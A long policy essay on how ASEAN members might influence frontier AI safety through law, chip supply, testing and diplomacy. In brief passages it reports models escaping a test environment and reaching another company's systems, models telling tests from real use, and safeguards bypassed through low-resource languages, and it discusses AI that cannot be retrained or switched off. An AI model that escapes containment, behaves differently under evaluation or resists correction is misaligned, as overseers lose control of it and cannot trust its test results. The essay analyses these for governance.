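# What Southeast Asian States Can Do to Shape Frontier AI Safety

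## Frontier AI, Southeast Asia and what counts as leverage

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. These models are trained on broad data so that they can do many tasks, from writing software to summarising a court judgment, and other companies build products on them. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models. None of these companies is based in Southeast Asia, a region of more than 700 million people and eleven governments. People there still use the models, and criminals elsewhere can use the models against them. Researchers disagree about how much those governments can influence how foreign companies build, test, secure and release frontier AI.

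### Who builds frontier models, and with what

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category once competitors release better ones. Legislators who want a fixed threshold use the number of operations used to train a model instead. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25.

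OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead among frontier AI developers, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. The article also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers.

These companies depend on compute, the processing power they use to create AI models (training) and to run the finished models for users (inference). Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first and heaviest phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski,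 2026) reports that costs at the leading edge grow by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier systems. At those rates, the successor to a $500 million project would cost between $2 billion and $6 billion two years later, so no Southeast Asian government can count on buying its way into the group.

### Where the safety of a model is decided

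Developers make most of the choices that determine a model's safety before anyone outside the company uses it. They can filter passages that contain dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad abilities, and refine it by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. Schwab and colleagues give an example of why this matters abroad. Through training data and safety tuning, developers determine whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, but someone may generate the material wherever the model is available.

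A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Developers sometimes let government scientists take part in evaluations before a model's release. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems.

The US government is also now involved in outside testers' access to models. In June 2026, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress nonetheless sees licensing in practice, and points to OpenAI, which at the government's request first released its GPT-5.6 model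 only to a small group of partners. Officials finalised the scheme in August but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the scheme stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to a testing institute in Singapore.

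Securing a frontier model means keeping thieves away from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and keeping the model itself inside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to contain several of its models. Running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated environment, they obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who switched off safeguards without securing the test environment, and reject the press's description of models "going rogue".

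When a developer releases a model, it either keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes them for anyone to download. Nobody can withdraw a published ("open-weight") model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the publication of its weights for later that month. Between the announcement and the scheduled publication, British and American government testers found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. It completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, in one attempt out of ten. Once the weights are published, governments in Jakarta, Hanoi and Beijing all have to deal with the model as it is.

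The role of Southeast Asian governments begins at deployment. A bank in Manila or a ministry in Kuala Lumpur decides what its chatbot may do, which filters to use and who monitors the results, and the inference may run in a nearby data centre. These layers of protection help, but attackers can get past them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers bypassed a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

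Frontier AI developers train and test their models, secure the weights and make release decisions outside Southeast Asia, apart from some data labelling that they contract out across borders. Deployment, some inference and any testing after release can happen inside the region. Schwab and colleagues argue that duties at one end of this sequence cannot straightforwardly replace duties at the other. A filter on a Thai hospital's chatbot does not prevent a criminal from misusing a copy of the same model on their own computer.

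### ASEAN and its eleven members

The region's main organisation is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which five governments founded in 1967. Its secretariat is in Jakarta. The January 2026 reprint of its Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven members: Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. Timor-Leste joined most recently, in October 2025.

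ASEAN members decide by consultation and consensus, so in practice a single government can hold up a common position. The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* makes the Summit, where heads of state or government meet twice a year, the supreme policy-making body, and commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs. ASEAN therefore has no regulator with authority over a member's AI policy, let alone over a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Digital ministers meet yearly, and a working group on AI, led by Singapore, reports to their senior officials. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the region's AI frameworks were all non-binding and members were putting them into practice unevenly.

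The members also differ widely in capacity. Singapore is the only one in Schwab and colleagues' sample of twenty "AI middle powers", their term for places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how companies deploy models and how governments regulate them. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore have each nominated an expert to the panel that advises Bengio's team. Some other governments are still trying to get their citizens online. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) puts internet penetration in the region at just over 73 per cent in 2024, which leaves roughly 190 million people without a connection. Roupakia and colleagues single out Cambodia for poor digital inclusion. A government in that position has few engineers to spare for examining frontier models, and because members decide by consensus, a regional measure has to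 suit it as well as Singapore. Chua and colleagues therefore recommend harmonising approaches rather than imposing uniform rules.

### Five routes of influence

Governments in the region have five plausible ways of reaching a frontier developer, or the great power behind it.

Southeast Asian states can pass laws that set conditions for selling or using models in their markets, or issue voluntary guidance of the kind ASEAN has issued since 2024. They can also use their position in the chip supply chain. Factories in the region, many of them in Malaysia, carry out late stages of chip production, and the region's customs officers decide how hard to look for restricted chips bound for prohibited buyers.

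Data centres are another possible source of leverage, because foreign companies that want to build them need land, electricity and permits, and a host government can attach conditions to all three.

Model testing needs less money and more skill. Southeast Asians speak over a thousand languages, many scarce in training data, so a local institute may find failures that testers working in English miss. Finally, diplomacy covers what governments say together in ASEAN and at international summits, and what they can obtain by joining rival groupings such as the US-led Pax Silica or the China-initiated World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

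### A test of leverage

Having a part in an industry is different from having power over it. Leverage here means the ability to change a developer's or a great power's conduct by granting or withholding something it needs and cannot easily replace. Four questions show whether a government has any:

1. What does the state control that a developer or great power needs?
2. How fast, and at what cost, can the other side replace it?
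3. What would withholding it cost the state?
4. Would the demand change safety, or only price and access?

The United States demonstrated its leverage on 12 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The US government eased the ban in stages, and international access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

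The American position was overwhelming on the first two questions, because Washington had legal authority over products that foreign customers had built into their daily work, and those customers could not replace them within days. The third question is less favourable to Washington. The French president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the episode with the work of the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman on "chokepoints", points in a global network where one state can cut others off. They sum this up as "coercion invites exit". They give the example of satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny the GPS signal led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars in total building or reviving their own systems.

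If the targets of a superpower's coercion usually respond by leaving, a small state whose asset is easier to replace should expect its own targets to leave sooner. In an invented example, factories in a country called Tanjung finish 20,000 of the 100,000 chips that an American developer has ordered for a four-month training run. Tanjung's government threatens to withhold those chips unless its scientists get two weeks with the new model before release. With only 80,000 chips, the run would take five months, assuming that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. But the chipmaker can move the work to another country within nine months, so Tanjung risks losing 30,000 jobs and orders that may never come back.

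So the threat amounts to about a month's delay for the developer, and Tanjung can probably make it only once. That might be enough to persuade the developer to allow two weeks of testing, which could reveal a dangerous ability in time to fix it. It would not secure a veto over release, because the developer would wait for the other factories instead. Tanjung might have got cheaper subscriptions if it had asked for them, but they would not have affected the model's safety. The threat also falls first on the chipmaker, which does not train the model and cannot grant what Tanjung wants.

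The fourth question is the easiest for governments to lose sight of, because good prices and access are worth having. Woodward and Rogoyski advise small and middle powers to negotiate guarantees against being cut off, which is easy to understand after June 2026. But guaranteed access to a model does not ensure that it has been well tested.

### Shaping models and protecting people

A government can also do a great deal to protect its own population without any leverage over developers. It can make banks check what an AI agent is allowed to do, require hospitals to report serious failures, and get public bodies to patch their software. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that much of the near-term cyber risk from AI lies in how organisations deploy and contain models, and that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A ministry can work on these problems at home, and success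 would make people safer, but it would not change the model that reaches them and everyone else.

A government influences how frontier models are made only if a developer trains, tests, secures or releases a model differently because of what that government did. A domestic rule might achieve this, but Schwab and colleagues record a disagreement about when. They cite Christoph (2026) for the view that an AI developer can usually sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, supplying full documentation in Europe and the legal minimum elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because rules on reducing risk may eventually require changes to the model itself, but holds that European requirements could shape frontier practice only if officials specify them early enough. Iradukunda (2025) is more confident of Europe's reach, arguing that the safety measures in the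 EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive enough to make the European standard the global baseline for companies that sign the code. Both arguments concern the European Union, a market that developers would be reluctant to leave. A Southeast Asian government that wants the same effect has to show that a developer would rather change its model than lose that country's customers.

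## The case for governing AI use at home and leaving frontier development to others

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, doubts that governments outside the United States and China can change how frontier developers build their models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), he argues that those who try will waste money and goodwill, and should work on how their own countries use AI instead. He writes for AI safety advocates, the funders, researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophic harm from very advanced systems. A minister in Bangkok with a small AI team must also choose between trying to influence frontier developers and governing AI use at home.

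### Why Leicht expects outside pressure to fail

Leicht accepts that a law on access to an important market can in principle change a model, but he doubts that such a law would hold once it seriously constrained developers. His main example is the EU's AI Act, which he describes as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and stuck with the assumptions of 2023. He thinks better of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, but he expects developers to enlist the US government to get around any provision that became a real burden. This is a prediction about how Brussels would behave under pressure, and delayed deadlines are only indirect evidence for it.

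Leicht also thinks the best moment for regulating American AI companies from abroad has passed. In his view, rules that work through a consumer market succeed most easily the first time, when mid-level officials can negotiate them quietly and companies build compliance systems before politicians take notice. He cites the EU's data protection law as a likely success. AI is now a matter for presidents, and Washington watches who regulates its companies. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," Leicht writes, and he does not expect a Democratic administration to bring it back. He sees no better prospects for treaties, because the United Nations cannot act on an issue against the wishes of a major power. In *What AI Summits Are For*, he extends the point to China, arguing that the US and Chinese governments both now consider AI too important to let others set its pace.

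Leicht credits two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, with being honest about what it would take to overcome that resistance. In their plan, a coalition of middle powers threatens to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He considers this politically impossible because the plan offers no way to back out and any member could gain a great deal by defecting.

Failed attempts can also do harm. American opponents can dismiss safety proposals as "European-style", and advocates who say they want foreign laws to constrain the United States make later treaties harder to secure. A government that uses its bargaining power to seek rules that benefit the whole world has less left for its own country's needs. The United States may also retaliate on an unrelated issue. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Leicht recalled that American negotiators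 had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. Vietnam and Malaysia would likewise have to consider their own trade with the United States.

### Risks without the gains

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI may take on its risks and miss its benefits. The risks cross borders easily. Criminals can use a model against people in a country where nobody has bought it, and foreign companies that use it can undercut local exporters. The benefits depend on whether a country has access to the model and whether its institutions can use it. A country with no frontier developer also can't tax one when its citizens lose work to AI.

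A hypothetical American retailer pays $6 million a year for a call centre in Cebu, then replaces it with an AI service that costs $2 million a year. The retailer saves $4 million and the American developer earns $2 million, while Cebu loses $6 million in income and the Philippine government loses the tax on it. Local companies could recover some of that money by using the same AI model to win new business, but only if they have access to it.

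In *Cut Off*, published in May 2026, Leicht expects access to become scarcer. Developers fear that criminals will misuse their best models and that competitors will copy them by training on their outputs. Each additional customer also uses scarce computing power, whereas another software licence costs almost nothing, so an interested buyer has little bargaining power. Once the US government oversees access, it can also use that control for other ends. Anthropic's first list of partners for its Mythos model, in April 2026, included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start. The US restriction on Anthropic's models followed in June.

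How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the task. In cyber defence or financial trading, AI systems compete directly, so no fixed level of ability is enough if an opponent has a better model. In manufacturing the delay may matter less. Leicht conceded to his interviewer, Tom Reed, that an early discovery gives little advantage while a factory still needs two years to turn it into a product, though he expects the advantage to grow as automation speeds up production.

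Leicht's *The Delhi Gap* reports that most people at the February 2026 AI summit in India expected frontier progress to level off and thought "good enough" domestic AI would serve almost every purpose. The expectation about frontier progress now looks wrong, since Anthropic announced its Mythos model less than two months later. But domestic AI may still be good enough for a ministry that wants to translate forms or summarise case files.

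### The work Leicht recommends

In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, make the positive case that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The questions in the summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation include how these countries can secure lasting access to imported models, how they can reform their public services, and which scarce goods or services they can supply to an AI-driven economy. Another is how they can support citizens when income moves from wages to capital and from their own economies to the countries that build AI.

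Leicht's *Import Imperatives* matches remedies for dependence on imported AI to the seriousness of the risk. If a supplier keeps raising prices, the customer needs software that works with several models. If a supplier rations access to keep computing power for itself, the customer needs providers in several places. For a complete cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic facilities for national security work and a weaker model from a friendly country as a fallback. He advises against trying to build a frontier model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he estimated that doing so would cost a group of rich democracies about $500 billion over four years, and he doubted that any treasury would pay its share.

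The safety part of the programme is resilience to misuse. Leicht thinks rich populations with unprepared governments will attract criminals early. He reasons that since those governments cannot regulate the models, a well-advised one would pay for defences. Governments need not do this alone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger together.

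None of this is meant to change a frontier model. Leicht allows that countries that become strong by pursuing their own interests could influence development again. He also grants that states with a large part in the chip supply chain have real leverage now, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

### How far the European lessons travel

Most of Leicht's evidence about regulation comes from Europe. His earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* uses the G20 without the United States and China as a rough proxy for the middle powers, and Indonesia is the only ASEAN member in the G20. Governments in the region therefore need to check each of his premises before relying on it.

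The premise about market power applies even more strongly to Southeast Asia. If the EU cannot hold developers to a burdensome rule, Thailand is unlikely to manage it alone, and ASEAN has no power to legislate for its members. But Ball himself provides some evidence against the premise. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that America's AI building boom assumes a worldwide market, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. Developers do seem to need foreign customers overall, though not necessarily those of any one Southeast Asian country.

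The premise about provoking Washington is weaker in Southeast Asia. Leicht has in mind binding law that costs American companies money, whereas Roupakia and colleagues found only non-binding AI frameworks in the region as of March 2025. Leicht himself says outside influence works best when specialists negotiate it out of public view. Scientists in Singapore testing a model alongside its developer fit that description better than the AI Act does. Such work would probably do little damage to goodwill, though it may also have little effect.

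Part of the advice does not fit the poorer members. Leicht and Ball write for countries with working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and treat the least developed nations as a separate case. Leicht says low- and middle-income countries usually have no vital assets that they could misuse to their lasting harm. He recommends Danish-style labour policy, in which employers can dismiss workers easily and the state pays generous temporary benefits and funds retraining. A government with a small tax base cannot simply copy that. Where many people still have no internet connection, adoption has to begin with getting them online. Governing AI use at home is itself expensive.

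Hedging between two suppliers complicates the argument further. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes ASEAN's approach to the rivalry between China and the United States as non-alignment. Leicht prefers American suppliers but accepts that "playing both sides" will serve some countries well. An American cut-off is less of a threat to a country with a second supplier, especially one whose models anyone can download. ORF Middle East notes that DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights in April 2026, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos.

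Leicht replies that Chinese companies seem to be giving up open releases. Moonshot AI's plan in July to publish the weights of Kimi K3 is evidence against that, although he could still say that open models trail the frontier where it matters most. Hedging may also reduce access to the best American models. Leicht expects Washington to examine a foreign company's ties to China before letting it use the most restricted systems. The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* draws the opposite lesson, that middle powers should be ready to turn to China if the United States denies them adequate access.

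Even if that threat worked, it would secure access rather than improve safety. A government that wants stronger safeguards gains little by threatening to move to a model with weak ones, such as Kimi K3.

### Three objections

Anthonio Oladimeji, whose work involves Nigerian officials and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, agrees with much of Leicht's essay but rejects the choice between national interest and global safety, because a Nigerian policymaker who understands misuse can both protect Nigerians better and contribute to international negotiations. Chatham House sees a domestic need for the same knowledge, since a country that relies on one superpower's AI needs the skills to monitor and evaluate it in case the terms get worse. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) goes further, arguing that authority moves to whoever controls audits and certification because AI systems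 are opaque and the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's. This lets technically capable states such as Singapore act as brokers, according to the paper.

The skills overlap. An engineer who checks whether a chatbot leaks a Malaysian bank's customer data can use some of the same methods to test for more dangerous behaviour. This weakens Leicht's point that the two kinds of work compete for the same few people, at least for testing. Diplomatic work, such as drafting a treaty, still doesn't help protect a bank. The claim about influence is less certain. Brokering works only if both sides want a broker, and certification changes a model only if the developer loses something by going without it.

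Another objection is that deployers cannot repair a model that its developer made unsafe, a limit Schwab and colleagues also stress. Leicht partly concedes this in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, writing that purely national measures are unlikely to deal with dangerous races between developers or the misuse of open models. In *Cut Off*, he proposes strengthening whatever a model might be used to attack, for example by screening the manufacture of proteins that someone could turn into a weapon. Such defences work against every model, including those whose developers ignore outside pressure. They do much less about undiscovered flaws or a model that escapes its developer's control. The objection therefore shows that someone has to work on the models themselves, but not that a Southeast Asian government can.

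Oladimeji also points out that a country cannot turn away from global governance if it was never part of it. Nigeria has 220 million people and, by this account, almost no representation where governments and companies make decisions about AI. Delegates from more than 100 countries, including more than twenty heads of state, attended the Delhi summit, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. But Leicht describes it as a trade show for most of them, with almost nobody but the AI companies and the American delegation at the serious meeting about frontier AI. More seats would help Laos or Timor-Leste influence rules that governments write together, but not decisions that a developer makes with Washington.

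### What would settle the argument

The dispute turns on several matters of fact:

- **Past changes.** Has a developer ever changed a model, a test or a release because a small state asked? One well-documented case would refute the claim that such states cannot influence development at all.
- **Retaliation.** Does Washington punish voluntary testing and non-binding guidance, or only laws that cost its companies money?
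- **Revenue.** How much do developers earn in Southeast Asia, and would they give it up sooner than alter a model?
- **The access gap.** How many months do foreign customers wait for the best models, and how far behind are the open Chinese ones in cyber defence?
- **Staff.** Do people who test AI for domestic use also find faults that developers then fix, or does each job take time from the other?

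## Three cases for trying to shape frontier AI: participation, bargaining and closing gaps

Leicht advises leaving frontier development alone, but other writers, some of them before his essay, have proposed ways to shape it. Some want Southeast Asian scientists and officials to help test models and write standards. Others want states without frontier developers to pool the parts of the AI supply chain they control and trade them for access to models or for safety terms. Still others think the region should first make sure that weak local oversight does not undo controls that other governments have set.

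### Participation: what local testers can add

Attackers can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that its developer hardly tested. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) starts from this weakness. Someone who finds that a dangerous request works in Khmer can use it from anywhere, so a developer has reason to repair its Khmer safeguards even if it earns almost nothing in Cambodia. Researchers have begun this work with tools such as Typhoon2-Safety, a classifier that screens a model's Thai output.

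The region also has long experience of organised cybercrime. Criminal groups run online scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos with hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them victims of trafficking. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that estimating how much a new model would help such criminals requires knowing how they work and what limits them. For example, a model that writes fluent Japanese would let a centre without Japanese speakers target people in Japan, but it would add little to a centre that already has such speakers.

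When this argument was written, AI agents were still mediocre at running scams, and in one proof of concept they completed a scam from start to finish only 36 per cent of the time. Agents have improved a great deal since then, as OpenAI's containment failure in July 2026 showed, which makes the argument more urgent.

Ee and Kraprayoon want government testing institutes to work with counterparts such as Singapore's, which joined American and British testers in a first joint pilot in November 2024. They also want tests of hacking and persuasion to reflect what the region's criminals can do. Companies such as OpenAI should test their safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, and sellers of defensive tools should adapt them to the region's needs and budgets. Richer countries and developers could also provide computing credits and places on exchange programmes for researchers. Nearly all of these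 proposals need the agreement of people outside the region.

Chua and colleagues focus on what ASEAN itself could do. They propose a task force on frontier AI and emergency risks, called SAFER, that would run crisis exercises, track progress in AI agents and coordinate members' diplomatic positions. A shared "technical corps" would send experts to international standards bodies, where small states can rarely afford to keep their own staff. The task force would close or merge into ASEAN's existing AI working group after a set period unless members agreed to renew it. Japanese and European aid could help pay for it.

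They suggest that Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines lead on research and that the other members adopt what works. Even the leaders have limited funds. Singapore has allocated about $37 million to the centre that serves as its AI safety institute, while Britain announced in 2024 that it would spend £100 million on AI safety research by 2030.

Chua and colleagues rate catastrophic risk as highly important but only moderately urgent for the region, because many governments still lack basic data protection and cybersecurity rules. Close to 70 per cent of their survey participants wanted governments to focus on harms to society rather than on existential risks. Chua and colleagues would therefore leave catastrophic risk to ASEAN, which could work out a common position while national ministries deal with more immediate problems. If consensus took too long, willing members could go ahead under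 the "ASEAN minus X" formula, which some of the bloc's economic agreements already use.

They describe Southeast Asian states as "price takers" with limited ability to control the course of frontier development, and expect these states to contribute mainly through how they deploy and regulate AI. Ee and Kraprayoon make the stronger claim that regional knowledge can change the models.

KRI (2025), from Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute, bases its case for regional cooperation on harms that cross borders. It puts worldwide losses to the scam centres at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. It recommends that ASEAN members share data and monitor incidents together, because even a well-prepared Malaysia is exposed to criminals in a less prepared neighbour. It also makes a bargaining argument based on customers rather than chips, as it expects a united bloc of 700 million people to do better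 in negotiations with large technology companies and stronger states.

When KRI wrote, Malaysia had already made an ASEAN AI safety network a main goal of its 2025 chairmanship. KRI expected the network to help the region present a common position, and urged Malaysia to keep promoting AI safety through it after the chairmanship ended. ASEAN adopted a declaration creating the network, ASEAN AI SAFE, on 26 October 2025. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network supports existing ASEAN bodies by gathering expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice. It would need a much stronger mandate to negotiate with a developer on behalf of 700 million people.

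The participation case is stronger when a developer cannot easily get the same knowledge elsewhere. Language knowledge is the weaker asset, because a company can hire Khmer speakers without going through the Cambodian government. Knowledge of the scam centres is harder to get, since much of it is in police files and the memories of people who escaped. A government that collected it carefully would have information that a testing team in San Francisco could not put together in a few weeks.

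### Bargaining: pooling chokepoints

Writers who favour bargaining doubt that good relations are enough. Less than two weeks before the American restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues (2026) draw a strategy from that episode. They argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the motive and the means to keep its best models to itself, a scenario they call "Chokepoint World". A country would then have its best chance of staying a customer if it supplied something that American developers could not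 do without. They consider such a position valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most.

Even a unique position in the supply chain can give a country little bargaining power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House presents it as a model of how a country can gain influence by specialising. But *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in talks over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because Washington could always escalate in another field, such as security, finance or trade.

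The essay's remedy is an "allied coalition" that pools its chokepoints and negotiates as one. It borrows a list from Judith Dada, who wrote in *The Economist* after the June restrictions:

- the Netherlands has ASML
- South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips
- Japan has chipmaking equipment
- Canada and Norway have energy
- Germany has industrial data
- Britain has talent and security expertise

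The essay concedes that the United States might split members off from the coalition one by one. But that could also cause the joint frontier model that Leicht priced at $500 billion to fail, and a failed coalition would cost far less. If the coalition held, its members could later use the same arrangements to build a model.

Pooling is appealing because the delay grows faster than the number of countries. In the invented case of Tanjung, one country withheld 20,000 of the 100,000 chips for a four-month training run, and the run took five months. If three such countries withheld 60,000 chips together, the same run would take ten months on the remaining 40,000, unless the chipmaker found other factories first. The delay would be six months instead of one. But the coalition would be fragile, because if one of the three gave in, the run would take six months and three weeks, and more than half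 of the delay would disappear. Washington would only have to win over one government, and could offer it the other two countries' orders.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious two-stage plan. The group expects American companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and fears that every other country will then be powerless against the US government.

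In the first stage, middle powers keep as much economic and military weight as they can. They host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to models, buy shares in frontier developers, adopt AI widely so that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy. They also build a relationship with China so that they can credibly threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment there instead if the United States denies them access. Forethought admits that this is well outside what politicians would consider today. Later, the middle powers would ask for "kill switches", which would let them destroy data centres in the United States if Washington broke the bargain.

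The second stage is insurance in case the first fails. Middle powers would insist that developers build superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought sees a serious problem with its own idea, because the promise would bind only if the US government could not retrain, replace or switch off the system. The government would therefore have to permanently give up some of its power to a machine. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check that this had happened.

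Both proposals are mainly about access, so they do poorly when judged by whether their demands would make models safer. Forethought's proposal does better than *The Future's Not Set*. It would have middle powers ask for a pause or slowdown if one country seemed about to dominate, press for disclosure of the specifications that govern AI systems inside the US government, and argue for military AI that obeys international law. It also lists risks of success. A world with more strong powers might have more wars and more racing between developers, and governments that start taking superintelligence seriously might speed up its development.

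Both plans leave out Southeast Asia. Dada lists no ASEAN member, and Forethought writes for Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The region helps assemble chips and supply critical minerals, but its states would find it hard to pool their bargaining power, even over minerals. Modern Diplomacy's *A Bundle of Chopsticks* (2026) rules out a body that would set quotas for rare earths, as OPEC does for oil, because ASEAN members avoid binding obligations. It suggests looser joint arrangements for dealing with foreign investors, and warns that recycling and Australian supplies could shrink the region's bargaining power.

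Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) adds that Indonesia and the Philippines have the most to pool because they produce most of the bloc's critical minerals, but that this also gives them the best reason to make their own deals. The paper also casts doubt on whether even ASEAN's new digital trade agreement can give the bloc collective leverage.

Some sympathetic writers reject the method itself. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea build more of their own capacity, but advises against using their supply positions to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they hope to avoid. Washington could respond by putting conditions on AI chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using its security ties. The danger is even more immediate for Southeast Asian exporters. Lowy Institute's *Between the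 superpowers* finds that the region's role as a connector between the American and Chinese economies, once a source of growth, has become a vulnerability.

Cristina Caffarra's *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) criticises Leicht's more recent suggestion that Europe combine its industrial strengths with American frontier models. She calls it a recipe for further capture by American companies. The same worry applies to Forethought's exchange of data centres for access. A host that gives up land and electricity for a promise of access becomes more dependent on the developer, and the US government can still override the promise.

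### Stopping superintelligence without the superpowers

A few proposals are concerned only with safety and would use collective pressure to stop the development of superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a treaty that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

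The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so that early signatories would not have to confront a superpower alone. ASEAN's eleven members together have about 8.5 per cent of the world's people and a little under 4 per cent of its output. That is less than half of the required population and about a fifth of the required output, so much larger economies would also have to join.

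The treaty would also hurt its own members. If neither superpower had joined, Malaysian factories might have to stop sending AI chips to American buyers, and Philippine companies might lose the American and Chinese models they work with. Under the proposal, members would impose each penalty together so that any retaliation fell on all of them. But Washington could still single out one member with a tariff or a generous offer, so members would face the same temptation to defect that Leicht saw in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan.

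Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, start from the opposite assumption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that limits the scale of training and bans dangerous research. Enforcement is still severe. MIRI's *Summary* lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, if those fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* divides enforcement between an international body, which would cut off access to the computing power and models it controls, and individual states, which could use collective off-switches or, at the extreme, intervene alone.

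All of these plans need members that can withstand an economic conflict with a superpower, and most ultimately allow for the use of force. No Southeast Asian government is well placed to lead such an effort, but one could still endorse the goal, or join once larger states had made the threat credible.

### Closing gaps: making other countries' controls work

Southeast Asian states can also shape frontier AI by closing gaps in enforcement. Controls on AI chips or dangerous training fail wherever nobody enforces them, and only the local government can inspect a warehouse in Johor or a data centre outside Bangkok. A state that does this well affects frontier development immediately, without having to join other countries' or companies' decision-making or make threats.

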